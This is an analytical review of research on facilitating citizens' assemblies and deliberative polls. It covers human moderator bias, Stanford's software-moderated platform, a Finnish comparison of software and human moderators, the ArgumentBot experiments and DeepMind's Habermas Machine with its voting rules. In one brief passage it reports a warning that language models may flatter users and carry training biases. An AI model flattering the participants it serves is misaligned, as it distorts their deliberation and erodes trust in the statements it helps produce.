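Von Schneidemesser and colleagues conclude that each style serves a different goal. They recommend dynamic facilitation for bringing out the full range of views and making sure everyone is heard, though it is tiring, and listeners fidgeted through the long turns. Mixed methods suit organisers who want people to get along and stay involved, but depend heavily on the facilitator's skill. Doing without a facilitator is cheap. Their shorter account of the project, *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes*, adds that the group without one produced the most output, even though it stopped after an hour and three quarters and left many topics unfinished.

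Each style was tested with only one group of five to seven people, so any of these differences could come from the participants rather than the style. The dynamic group may have reported more varied perspectives because its members listened to one another for longer, as the researchers suggest, or because they disagreed more. The most satisfied group also noticed the least disagreement, so satisfaction is a poor measure for organisers who want disagreements to surface.

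The recordings are more informative than the averages. In the group without a facilitator, a man proposed how to proceed, nobody objected, and he took up 31% of the speaking time. The others made a woman the scribe, and one of them remarked that women mostly have better handwriting. She then kept the group on each topic until it had said something specific enough to write down. These two members had taken over the facilitator's job, he by stepping forward and she because the others pushed her into it. The professional facilitators did not even out speaking time either. It followed a similar pattern in all three groups, and in each the two quietest members were women.

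### Whether professional neutrality solves the problem

Few assemblies would hire a facilitator who reads out speeches for one side. Researchers broadly agree that facilitators should be impartial. *Facilitators as guardians of inclusion?*, Huttunen's study of a Finnish deliberative poll, builds on a more demanding standard from the political theorist Claudia Landwehr, who holds that a facilitator's most important duty is to make sure that all members take part and that diverse opinions come up. The main reply to the Yale and São Tomé results is that facilitators can be trained in these norms, and the Tanzanian poll supports this reply. An experiment by Farrar and colleagues, cited by Spada and Vreeland, also supports it. The experiment compared active and passive moderators who kept their views to themselves and found no robust difference in participants' opinions on policy.

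Pierce, Neeley and Budziak (2007), in *Can Deliberative Democracy Work in Hierarchical Organizations?*, conclude that trained moderators, and deliberation itself, reduce the advantage of people whose knowledge carries more authority. According to Spada and Vreeland, the same study found that participants see the procedure as fairer when moderators express no views. This gives organisers a practical reason to insist on neutrality, but high fairness ratings don't show that a moderator was neutral. At Yale, 66 of the 107 students heard their moderator argue for one side in the first discussion alone, and none objected to the process, even in anonymous evaluations.

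A facilitator who is impartial between options can still have a preference about how the discussion ends. Mansbridge and colleagues, whose work von Schneidemesser and colleagues review, found that facilitators judge their own success by the group's atmosphere and its progress towards the goal. Spada and Vreeland suspect that professionals favour agreement, partly because many of them trained in conflict resolution and partly because they want participants to enjoy themselves. That preference might explain why deliberative polls don't polarize people while laboratory discussions without moderators do. Strandberg and colleagues found some direct evidence in an experiment where discussion rules upheld by a trained facilitator reduced polarization among like-minded people. Many organisers would welcome that effect, but a facilitator's wish for harmony could also keep an objection out of an assembly's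 final report when it should have been included.

Some scholars doubt that facilitators can be neutral. Dillard argues that they inevitably help determine where a discussion goes, and Moore describes a constant tension between making deliberation possible and dominating it. According to Landwehr, facilitators may not only set up a discussion and enforce its rules but also keep emotions in check, bring in missing arguments, and summarize what the group thinks. These last three tasks require judgements about substance, such as which arguments are missing, and the profession has no shared standard for making them. *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes* calls facilitation "something of a black box" and considers it plausible that a facilitator trained in psychology and one trained in sociology would get entirely different recommendations from the same group.

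Organisers can guard against moderator bias without settling this argument. Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them, asking moderators about their own views in advance, pairing moderators who disagree, and assigning them to groups at random. The French convention on the end of life also used guarantors as a safeguard. These measures are sensible, but the Yale experiment did not test any of them. Guarantors can also more easily spot a moderator who argues for euthanasia than one who closes a topic two minutes early.

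There are no comparable measurements from citizens' assemblies. An assembly that already reshuffles its groups at random, as the French one did, could survey its facilitators beforehand, assign them to tables at random and check whether tables with the same facilitator write similar proposals. There are few descriptions even of what facilitators do. In *Listening Across Differences*, a study of facilitators in the Austrian state of Vorarlberg, Zubizarreta-Ada (2025) notes that their experience has rarely been explored. In *Global facilitation revisited*, Morán, Stasiak and colleagues find that the role is especially neglected outside the West.

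The largest gap in the evidence concerns facilitators' notes and drafts. The experiments at Yale and in Tanzania measured individual opinions, which participants recorded themselves. In an assembly, a facilitator's notes may determine which of a table's ideas reach the plenary and how they are worded. The nearest thing to a test of this is the Tanzanian check on how facilitators described their groups. Without knowing how often human notes and drafts contain errors, organisers can't say whether an AI summarizer distorts a discussion more or less than the person it would replace.

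## What happens when software moderates the discussion

Software can do much of a neutral facilitator's job by following simple rules. A Stanford University team that includes James Fishkin built such a system because it wanted to run far more discussion groups than it could staff. Fishkin's colleague Alice Siu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for artificial intelligence, that she dreams of hundreds of thousands of groups deliberating at once, and that training thousands of human moderators would be too hard.

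### How the Stanford platform runs a group

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which also ran the two polls with Meta, puts about ten people into a video call without a human moderator. The organisers write an agenda of proposals beforehand, with some initial arguments for and against each. All the groups discuss this agenda in parallel, under the same settings.

*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a typical session. Members watch a welcome message and a video explaining the buttons, then introduce themselves. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that everyone can see, and the current speaker's picture is larger than the others. Turns last up to 45 seconds in the version that Fishkin's team describes in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025). The software prompts members who are not taking part and intervenes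 when someone uses uncivil language.

The software polls the members on whether they have discussed the proposal enough and covered the arguments on both sides. It introduces the next proposal when a majority agrees or time runs out. It also helps the group choose its top two questions for the experts.

Very little of this moderation needs AI. The queue, timer, agenda and votes follow simple rules, and the software can identify quiet members to prompt by counting who has spoken. The platform does need AI to recognise speech for its almost instant transcripts. It must also process what people say to respond to incivility, although a list of banned words could do this crudely. Fishkin's team calls the platform "AI-assisted" because the members make decisions themselves, such as whether they are ready to move on. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) likewise explain in *Technology-Supported Moderation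 in Online Deliberation* that they wanted groups to take ownership of the conversation rather than rely on a moderator with a persona.

This design prevents some of the bias that human moderators can introduce, such as by nodding at speakers they agree with or leaving an objection out of a summary. The software has no opinion on nuclear power, gives no sign of approval, and does not summarize the discussion. But its rules can still affect the result. In the Yale experiment, a rule about turns and time limits seemed to help the unpopular option in one of two votes. On the Stanford platform, the 45-second limit suits people who can make a point quickly, and a majority can vote to move on while the minority still has something to say.

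### A national poll on climate change

Fishkin's team used the platform in 2021 for a deliberative poll called America in One Room: Climate and Energy. A nationally representative sample of 962 people deliberated in 104 small groups, and a control group of 661 answered the same surveys without deliberating.

Participants' opinions changed significantly from their own earlier answers on 66 of the 72 proposals in the survey, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Fishkin's team also ran a stricter test, which compared participants with a control group on the 27 questions where at least 15% of each party had started at opposite extremes. Participants' answers changed significantly relative to the control group's on 22 of those questions.

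The parties moved closer together, mainly because Republicans changed their minds. On many proposals, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Majorities of Republicans came to favour faster adoption of renewable energy, though most remained wary of phasing out oil and gas by 2050. Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear power plants. As in their earlier poll in Dallas, the researchers count any narrowing of the gap as depolarization, even if nearly all the change comes from one party.

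The software only managed turns, so it is much less likely than human moderators to have caused this lopsided shift towards climate action. The briefing materials, the experts and the other participants remain possible causes. The organisers tried to balance the materials and the panels, but the control group cannot show which of these caused the shift, because it heard neither the experts nor any discussion.

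A year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers surveyed both groups again. Among people who called climate change the most important issue for their vote, participants were about 10% more likely than controls to want Democrats to control Congress. Among those who thought climate unimportant, participants were 23% less likely to want this. Deliberation had apparently tied people's votes more closely to their views on climate change. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or the state of democracy, which participants had not discussed.

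This finding is weaker than it looks because people rated the importance of climate change a year after the event. Deliberation may have affected who rated it highly, so the participants and controls who called it their top issue may have been different kinds of people to begin with. The evidence that deliberation made climate matter more to people's votes is also more consistent than the evidence that it changed which party they wanted in control.

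The climate poll is good evidence that people can deliberate productively without a human moderator. But it had no human-moderated groups, so it cannot show whether the software produced more or less change than a good human moderator would have. Fishkin's team notes that participants rated the platform at least as highly as people had rated events with human moderators, but those ratings came from different people at different events.

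### Software against human moderators in Finland

The Finnish Citizens' Parliament of November 2023, a deliberative poll despite its name, provided the missing comparison. Members discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues invited 30,000 people at random, according to their 2024 report for the Finnish parliament, *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*. Of the 2,333 who volunteered, 671 took part, each for one weekend.

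A lottery assigned participants to one of three settings. The first had 237 people in online groups moderated by the Stanford platform. Another 234 people joined Zoom groups with human moderators, and 200 met face to face in a Helsinki hotel, in groups run by the same moderators. All participants received the same briefing materials and could question experts.

The table combines results from Jäske's (2024) presentation of the early findings, *Demokratiateemaryhmä*, with the satisfaction figures from Grönlund and colleagues. It shows average support for each initiative before and after the weekend, on a 0–10 scale.

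| | Software, online | Human moderator, online | Human moderator, face to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised rooms for drug users | 5.5 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 5.9 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 → 5.4 | 4.0 → 5.0 | 4.1 → 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 → 7.1 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 7.0 → 5.2 |
| Abolish a tax on diesel vehicles | 6.2 → 5.5 | 6.2 → 5.0 | 6.0 → 4.2 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 31% → 51% | 32% → 58% | 30% → 54% |
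| Very or fairly satisfied with the event | 83% | 93% | 95% |

Average opinion moved in the same direction in all three settings on every initiative. Herne and Grönlund conclude in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall, despite slight differences in degree.

That is a fair summary of the results on drugs, where the software-moderated groups changed slightly more than the online groups with a human moderator. It fits the results on fuel less well. Support for keeping fuel prices reasonable fell by 1.8 points face to face, by 1.4 online with a human moderator, and by 0.4 with software. Jäske describes the software-moderated groups as an exception to the fall in support.

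A possible reason is that fuel taxation is harder to discuss. Jäske describes it as technical and therefore difficult, and the drug questions as easier. Human moderators could help a group that had run out of things to say, but a speaking queue does little when nobody wants to speak. This is a guess based on four initiatives, but it is worth testing because many of the questions governments put to assemblies are technical.

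In the Geneva experiment, the discussions with the least substance changed the most participants' opinions, so less opinion change is not necessarily a worse result. Learning is a better measure, and by that measure the software did nearly as well as the human moderators. The share of correct answers rose by 20 percentage points in the software-moderated groups, compared with 26 in the human-moderated groups online and 24 face to face.

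### Why no significant difference does not mean no difference

In *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, an earlier abstract of the study, Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues predicted that changes in opinion and knowledge would not differ between the three settings. A study can appear to confirm such a prediction simply because it is too small to detect a difference.

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a large one. To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers have to decide how big a difference would matter in practice, then show that every difference in the confidence interval (the range reasonably compatible with the data) is smaller than that.

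The initiative on rooms for drug users is a good example. Support rose by 0.7 points with software and by 0.5 with a human moderator online, a difference of 0.2. Jäske's presentation does not give the spread of individual changes, so suppose that their standard deviation was 3 points. The margin of error for the difference would then be:

1.96 × 3 × √(1/237 + 1/234) ≈ 0.54

The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.7. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. But it also includes 0.5, so an organiser could not rule out a half-point difference, which is as large as the entire change in the human-moderated groups.

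The same calculation for fuel prices gives a difference of 1.0 and an interval from about 0.5 to 1.5, which excludes zero. The true intervals would be somewhat wider, because members of a group influence one another and so provide less information than the same number of separate individuals. Even so, the fuel-price difference is probably too big to be due to chance. The Finnish experiment suggests that software and human moderators produced broadly similar results on some questions and different results on at least one.

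Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had the same problem when it compared online and in-person workshops. In 2025 it randomly assigned 280 people to 36 human-facilitated workshops on AI in public services, half of them online. Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports that people enjoyed the in-person workshops more, by about half a point out of 10, and that there were no other detectable differences. Nesta accepts that this does not prove the formats are identical, but argues that any difference it missed is probably smaller than the one in enjoyment. This does not follow, because the other outcomes used different scales. Participants rated the quality of deliberation 4.76 out of 5 on average, which left almost no room for one format to score higher than the other. Nesta also has an interest in the result, because it offers to run online workshops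 for clients on its own platform.

### What participants missed

The Finnish experiment found its clearest difference in participants' satisfaction. Moving from a hotel to Zoom, with a human moderator in both, lowered the share of satisfied participants by only two percentage points. Replacing the human moderator with the Stanford platform lowered it by another ten. Participants seem to have minded losing the human moderator more than moving online, although the switch from Zoom to less familiar software may explain part of the ten-point drop.

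According to Jäske, people in the software-moderated groups felt least strongly that they had played an important role, dared to say what they really thought and been listened to. They also gave the lowest ratings for how well others justified their opinions. More surprisingly, they judged the software the least even-handed moderator, although it has no views and treats every request to speak the same way.

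The likely explanation is that a queue gives turns only to people who ask for them, so treating everyone in it equally doesn't ensure equal participation. Jäske notes that the human moderators had plenty of work encouraging quiet members and holding back loud ones. The software can prompt quiet members too, but an automatic reminder is easier to ignore than a question from a moderator who has noticed that they look doubtful.

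In Lovio's report on the first results, *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, project co-leader Kimmo Grönlund said that the setting did not seem to affect participants' experience significantly. Grönlund and colleagues corrected this in a later report, which found that the differences in satisfaction were statistically significant, although ratings were high in every setting. Co-leader Kaisa Herne told Lovio that automated moderation is considerably cheaper. For a consultation with 10,000 people, 83% satisfaction at a much lower cost is a good bargain. An assembly of 150 people has less reason to accept lower satisfaction, because it needs only about fifteen moderators at a time.

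The comparison was also a fairly easy test for the software. Grönlund and colleagues told their human moderators to step in only if the discussion stalled or if someone dominated, stayed silent or was disrespectful, and the software had the same job. These instructions made the human moderators act rather like software, so the experiment provides little evidence about how software would compare with the professional in Magdeburg who brought in the perspectives of people who weren't in the room.

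### A language model that joins the discussion

A rule-based queue cannot bring in missing perspectives, because that part of the facilitator's job requires judgement about substance. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested whether a language model could. Their program, ArgumentBot, joined groups of four or five British adults in ten-minute text chats about whether healthcare should use AI.

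The researchers first asked 66 experts from politics, universities and civil society for arguments on the subject and compiled a list. Two, five and eight minutes into each chat, the language model compared the conversation with the list, identified the arguments that nobody had mentioned and picked one at random. It posted a message beginning "Have you considered", followed by the argument and a short explanation that the researchers had written. In one group, ArgumentBot brought up AI's ability to spot rare symptoms just after somebody had wondered how empathetic a chatbot would be. A participant agreed that AI would have much larger databases, and the group went on to discuss whether nurses would lose their jobs.

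Vuk and colleagues ran the experiment twice in 2024, with 1,786 people and then with 2,611. They randomly assigned groups to chat either without the bot or with the bot under different names. The table shows how many different arguments from the list each group's members mentioned on average, excluding the bot's messages.

| Name shown in the chat | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
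| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | – | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | – | 16.6 |

In both experiments, groups with the bot mentioned more arguments. The average increase per person across all versions of the bot was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.11 in the second. In the second experiment, the bot had no significant effect per person when it appeared as an ordinary participant. The version called a moderator increased the number of arguments in both experiments, perhaps because people pay more attention to someone with a role, or because the chat highlighted its messages in orange.

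The bot introduced three arguments into each chat, but groups with it mentioned only between one and two more arguments than groups without it. Members may simply have been replying to the bot, since a reply to one of its arguments would count as mentioning it. Discussing more arguments also may not change anyone's mind. Goyal and colleagues analysed college discussions and found no detectable link between new ideas and how far opinions moved.

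Telling people that the moderator was AI did not remove the benefit. The effect per person was 0.23 standard deviations when the label was "Moderator" and 0.15 when it was "AI Moderator", and the second effect is statistically significant on its own. Vuk and colleagues conclude that disclosure makes no difference, because the gap between the two effects is not significant. But the effect was a third smaller with the AI label, and the experiment cannot rule out a real reduction, which is the same problem as in the Finnish evidence. The experiment also tested only people who had already joined the chat, so it cannot show whether the label would keep others away, as surveys about AI-run discussions suggest it might.

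ArgumentBot did not even out how much people wrote. In the second experiment, people in groups moderated by a bot rated both members' opportunity to contribute and the representation of different views almost 0.2 standard deviations lower than people in unmoderated groups did. The first experiment found a smaller effect on representativeness and none on opportunity. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot took up attention in a very short chat and raised points unrelated to what people were discussing. They compared it only with having no moderator, so a human who interrupted three times in ten minutes might have had similar effects.

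ArgumentBot relies on a language model, but experts supplied its arguments and the researchers wrote its explanations, so the model could not invent a claim or slant its wording. This makes the bot easy to check, but it can only detect that an argument is missing if the argument is on the experts' list. Vuk and colleagues point out that their list contained no fringe opinions, which may have made people who hold such opinions feel less represented. A bot that composed its own arguments would not be restricted to a list, but it could invent or slant claims, and these experiments do not show how well it would perform.

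### Language models in real assemblies

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models could check civility, recommend comments and protect equal participation for tens of thousands of participants at once, when human moderators would be far too expensive. They maintain that none of this requires AI to make judgements on participants' behalf, but that is doubtful for at least two of these tasks. Software that flags uncivil comments has to judge whether an angry remark is abuse or a legitimate complaint, and software that recommends comments has to judge which ones deserve attention. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland also warn that language models may flatter users and carry biases from their training.

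Actual assemblies have been more cautious. In January and February 2025, Finnish researchers ran a citizens' assembly on household energy (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, *Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena*, 2025). More than 50 people met for six days, partly online, and wrote recommendations for the government. ChatGPT condensed and sorted the groups' output and helped draft the final text, but trained human moderators ran the discussions.

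Even this limited role drew objections. After hearing from experts, the small groups wrote questions for them. Members decided on their questions themselves at the second meeting, but ChatGPT condensed the groups' questions at the first and third. Some participants said its versions were too general and not critical enough, which matters because experts can answer a general question vaguely. Human facilitators can soften a question too, but members can argue with them on the spot. Jäske and her co-authors recommend that participants should always be able to check and edit what the AI produces.

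Newer experiments also use language models to support the discussion rather than run it. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a randomized experiment from spring 2026 in which about 400 Finnish university students discussed the use of AI in higher education. The experiment varied whether students used AI to learn about the subject and whether AI helped combine their views. This should help separate two uses that the energy assembly mixed together, though students discussing AI at university are not typical of the public. In *Beyond Moderation*, a working paper from Stanford, a language model writes possible consensus statements between rounds of an online discussion, and participants vote on them. Nobody appears to have published a randomized trial in which a language model ran the small-group discussions of a real citizens'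 assembly.

The case for automated moderation rests mainly on simple software used in deliberative polls. When software runs a queue, a timer and a fixed agenda, people still learn and change their minds, though fewer are satisfied afterwards. The experiments with language models show only that a bot with a prepared list can get strangers to mention more arguments in a ten-minute chat. Neither result covers the biggest difference between an assembly and a poll, which is that assembly members have to agree on a text.

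## How an AI system writes a statement the group can accept

The Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to have AI draft the text that an assembly's members agree on. Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher whose theory of democracy centres on people reasoning together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in experiments with 5,734 people and published the results in *Science* as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

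The system drafts many statements, predicts how each participant would rank them and holds a vote using the predicted rankings. This design is still relevant because newer systems mostly borrow these steps or try to fix them. But the system runs on a language model from 2022, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models write.

### From opinions to a statement

Participants worked in groups of up to five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and never talked to one another. Tessler and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2026 paper, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, add detail on how the voting works:

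1. Each participant writes a short paragraph giving a position and the reasons for it.
2. A language model takes in all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, called the reward model, takes one participant's paragraph and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with it. Repeating this for every person and candidate gives a predicted ranking for each participant.
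4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and keeps one winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. The participants rank these four statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement.
6. The participants criticise that statement in writing. The system drafts revised versions from the criticisms and the original paragraphs, and the participants rank again.
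7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. In the first round, the system writes 64 drafts and uses simulated votes to eliminate 60 of them before participants see and vote on the remaining four.

When the DeepMind team tested versions of the system with parts missing, they found that this simulated election, rather than the drafting, contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements. But if the reward model gets someone's preferences wrong, the system counts votes that person would not have cast. Tessler and colleagues worry that this would happen more often to people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. That would help, but checking predictions for dozens of drafts would take up much of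 the time the system saves.

### How DeepMind trained the two models

Both models began as copies of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The training method comes from an earlier system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built, tested with 3,211 people in Britain, and described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). The researchers wrote 152 political questions, had Chinchilla generate thousands more, and removed those likely to attract extremist views. Participants in groups of four or five then wrote their opinions on the questions and gave the model's draft statements two ratings from 1 to 7, one for quality and one for how much they agreed with the statement.

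Bakker and colleagues trained the drafting model to imitate about 3,900 statements that participants had rated highly for quality. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage because they wanted the drafts to take a wide range of positions. The system relied on the later selection step to find agreement.

The reward model learned from pairs of statements that the same person had rated at least two points apart for agreement. Given that person's opinion, it had to give a higher score to the statement they preferred. By the second round of training, it had about 10,400 such pairs. For the Habermas Machine, DeepMind repeated the process with 2,110 people recruited online and trained the reward model on participants' rankings. Too few of these participants were over 65.

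To test whether the system won approval by writing pleasant generalities that anybody would accept, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some participants' opinions. Those participants agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others on a seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. The gap shows that the statements reflected what people in the group had written, but it is small enough to suggest that much of their appeal was general.

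### The voting rule is a political choice

Suppose five people rate three drafts, X, Y and Z, from 1 to 7. Three give X a 7, Y a 6 and Z a 1. The other two give X a 1, Y a 6 and Z a 7. Which draft should the group adopt?

| Rule | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Beats Y and Z, 3–2 | Beats Z, 3–2 | Loses to both | X |
| Highest total | 23 | 30 | 17 | Y |
| Highest product | 343 | 7,776 | 49 | Y |
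| Best worst score | 1 | 6 | 1 | Y |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares each pair of statements by majority vote. A statement that beats every other wins. Sometimes the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then looks for chains of victories linking each pair of statements, measures each chain by its narrowest victory, and favours the statement with the stronger chain leading to the other. The example contains no circle, so the method picks X.

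X is an odd choice for a system meant to find common ground, because two of the five people give it the lowest possible rating, while everybody gives Y a 6. The Schulze method cannot take these ratings into account because it uses only the order in which people rank the statements. X beats Y because three people rank it higher, even though they like Y almost as much.

The other rules in the table are the ones that Bakker and colleagues tried in 2022. All three belong to one family of formulas, which economists call social welfare functions. If u₁ to uₙ are the participants' ratings, the group's score for a statement is:

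W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied person. At α = 0 the formula gives the average rating, so it ranks statements in the same order as the total rating would. As α grows, the score approaches the lowest rating in the group. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule uses the nth root of the product of the n ratings instead.

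These rules can disagree with one another too. Suppose everyone gives Y a 2 instead of a 6, perhaps because it is too vague to be worth adopting. Y now scores 2 whatever the value of α. X scores 4.6 at α = 0, 3.2 at α = 1 and 2.06 at α = 2, then falls below 2 as α rises further. If the designer sets α at 1, the group gets X, which three people love and two hate. If α is 3, the group gets Y, which all five dislike, and no mathematical argument can settle which outcome is better.

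Tessler and colleagues give a good reason for moving from ratings to rankings. Adding up ratings assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and it rewards exaggeration. In the first example, the majority could get X adopted under the highest-total rule by pretending to dislike Y. If all three gave Y a 3, its total would fall to 21, below X's 23. Their real ranking would not change, so a ranking rule gives them no reason to pretend.

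But using rankings does not require majority rule. Chooi and colleagues propose a standard called the proportional veto core, which lets a minority block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the alternatives. The smaller the minority, the larger this share has to be. In the example, the two dissenters make up 40% of the group, so to block a statement they must agree that more than 60% of the statements are better. They both prefer Y and Z to X, which is two thirds of the statements, so they can block X. The majority can block Z in the same way, and nobody can block Y.

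This standard protects minorities better than the Schulze method does, but both use only rankings, so neither distinguishes a good compromise from one that everybody dislikes. People's rankings are the same whether they rate Y at 6 or at 2, so the veto core picks Y in both cases.

Another reason DeepMind chose the Schulze method is that it ignores exact copies. A language model often writes several nearly identical drafts, which can split the vote under simpler voting rules. Chooi and colleagues reply that ignoring copies can lead to a bad result. If there are 99 interchangeable neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, the insulting draft wins if a slight majority prefers it, even though the model almost never writes such things. Under their standard, even a small minority could block that draft, because its members would prefer 99% of the alternatives.

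It is less clear how often the choice of rule matters in practice. In an experiment by Bakker and colleagues, the system selected statements by average, product or worst score, and participants rated the results. No rule did reliably better than the others, even on the measure it used to select statements. The only statistically significant difference was that statements chosen for the highest average left the least satisfied person happier than statements chosen to please that person.

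The researchers suggest that statements with a high average already tend to satisfy dissenters. Errors in the reward model are another possible reason. A rule based on the worst score depends on a single prediction, so one error can decide the winner, while averaging reduces the effect of each error. Chooi and colleagues found larger differences in a simulation in which ChatGPT wrote statements for 100 invented people and ranked the statements from each person's point of view. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that sizeable minorities could have blocked under the veto core. The choice of rule probably matters most when a group is deeply divided and the drafts differ widely, which is also when people are most likely to dispute the result.

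Majority rule could also let a minority prevail when a large group reaches its statement in stages. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement at each table, then combining the tables in clusters of ten and finally combining the ten clusters. If a majority prevailed at every level, 216 people (six at each of six tables in each of six clusters) could in theory outvote the other 784. Random seating makes this extreme case very unlikely, but a statement that wins a small majority at every level may still lack a large majority overall.

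### What the 2024 experiments found

People playing the role of mediator read the participants' opinions and wrote group statements to compare with the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statements and rated them as more informative, clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share preferring the AI at just over 56%. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements higher.

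The AI's advantage over the human mediators is real but modest, and the competition was fairly weak. If people had no preference, they would have chosen the AI's statements 50% of the time. The mediators were lay people recruited for the study, not professional facilitators. Their task also suited a language model, since they had to merge a handful of paragraphs and couldn't ask the participants what they meant. A professional would normally question participants, test possible compromises aloud and notice who was unhappy.

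Although the system outperformed the human mediators, Tessler and colleagues accept that human mediators are competitive in groups of this size and see the main opportunity in speed and scale. The system wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. No person could read and reconcile a thousand paragraphs in a reasonable time, but the experiments did not show that the Habermas Machine could do it well.

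Participants approved more of the statements revised after the round of criticism than of the first versions. The researchers report that this held after they allowed for people's tendency to value something more when they have put more effort into it.

Groups also ended up less divided than they began. As the online deliberative polls showed, disagreement can fall just because people answer the same question twice. This is less likely to explain the result in the Habermas Machine study, because views did not converge in the same way when participants exchanged opinions directly, without a mediator. The statements therefore seem to have had an effect. Participants may have found the reasoning in them convincing, or may have learned from them where the group stood and moved towards it. They almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view in later surveys, but they may still have conformed.

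The researchers then repeated the procedure with a demographically representative sample of people in the UK, which they called a virtual citizens' assembly. The main findings held, and on some topics the separate groups' views shifted in the same direction. Unlike members of an ordinary assembly, these participants communicated through the system instead of meeting. The designers had also deliberately focused on combining opinions fairly and did not address how well informed those opinions were.

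### How much of the minority's view survived

A statement can get high average approval even if it leaves out the views of the one or two people who disagree. To check for this, the DeepMind team converted each opinion and each winning statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They calculated which mixture of the participants' opinions came closest to the winning statement. If two of five members were in the minority, for example, a proportional statement would draw about 40% of its content from their opinions.

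The first statements gave opinions weight roughly in proportion to how many participants held them. After the round of criticism, minority opinions had more than their proportional weight, probably because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it and so supply most of the material for the revision. The team also looked for signs that biased statements had pulled participants' views in one direction, and found no statistical relationship.

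These results are reassuring evidence that the system doesn't leave minorities out of the text, but they are less informative about whether minorities get anything they want. A statement could say "some of us worry that 16-year-olds are too easily influenced" and then recommend lowering the voting age anyway. The acknowledgement would move the statement's embedding closer to the minority's opinions, but the majority would still have won on the only point to be decided. Chooi and colleagues add that the finding is an average across many groups. Unlike a veto rule, it gives no guarantee to the minority in any particular group.

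The finding also suggests that the round of criticism is more valuable than the approval ratings alone might indicate. An organiser who skipped it to save five minutes would remove the stage where dissenters had the most influence on the text.

### Did participants trust the system for the wrong reasons?

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different objection in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science* in May 2025. They argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, without understanding the design choices behind it, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the philosophy research group MINT. Pearce, in *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, quotes their reminder that the same opinions can lead a group to a very different decision if the voting procedure changes.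 They say that changing the model's parameters would likewise change which statements the system selects.

In the example of X, Y and Z, someone who rates statement X as "unbiased" may not know that another reasonable rule would have produced Y. If they learned this, they might still accept X, but because of their view of majority rule rather than a belief that the computer had found the answer. A high fairness rating doesn't show which of these reasons a person has for accepting the statement.

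Human mediators make the same choices less openly. A person who drafts a group statement also has to decide whether to please three people greatly or five people moderately, and may not realise they have done so. Critics can at least inspect a written voting rule, and organisers can change it. This is an advantage only if the organisers publish the rule and explain it in terms that participants understand.

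Tessler and his co-authors do not appear to have published a direct reply. They accept part of the argument in their 2026 paper, since they treat the voting rule as something designers can adjust to suit different ideas of fairness, for instance by giving minorities more weight. They are more concerned about the opposite problem, that people will distrust a good statement because an algorithm produced it. They recommend explaining clearly how the system works, which would address both problems.

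The objection is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it fairly easily by showing all participants the same winning statement, telling only some of them which statement would have won under another rule, and comparing the two groups' ratings. If the informed group rates the statement lower, part of the approval measured in 2024 came from a mistaken belief about the system.

### Successors and newer models

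Language models have improved greatly since Chinchilla, and any leading chatbot can now routinely draft a fluent statement from five paragraphs. Predicting what a particular person will think of that statement may still be hard. In the 2024 study, the reward model based on Chinchilla predicted participants' preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model did, because it had been trained on this task. Current models may do better, but nobody appears to have used one to repeat the comparison with human mediators.

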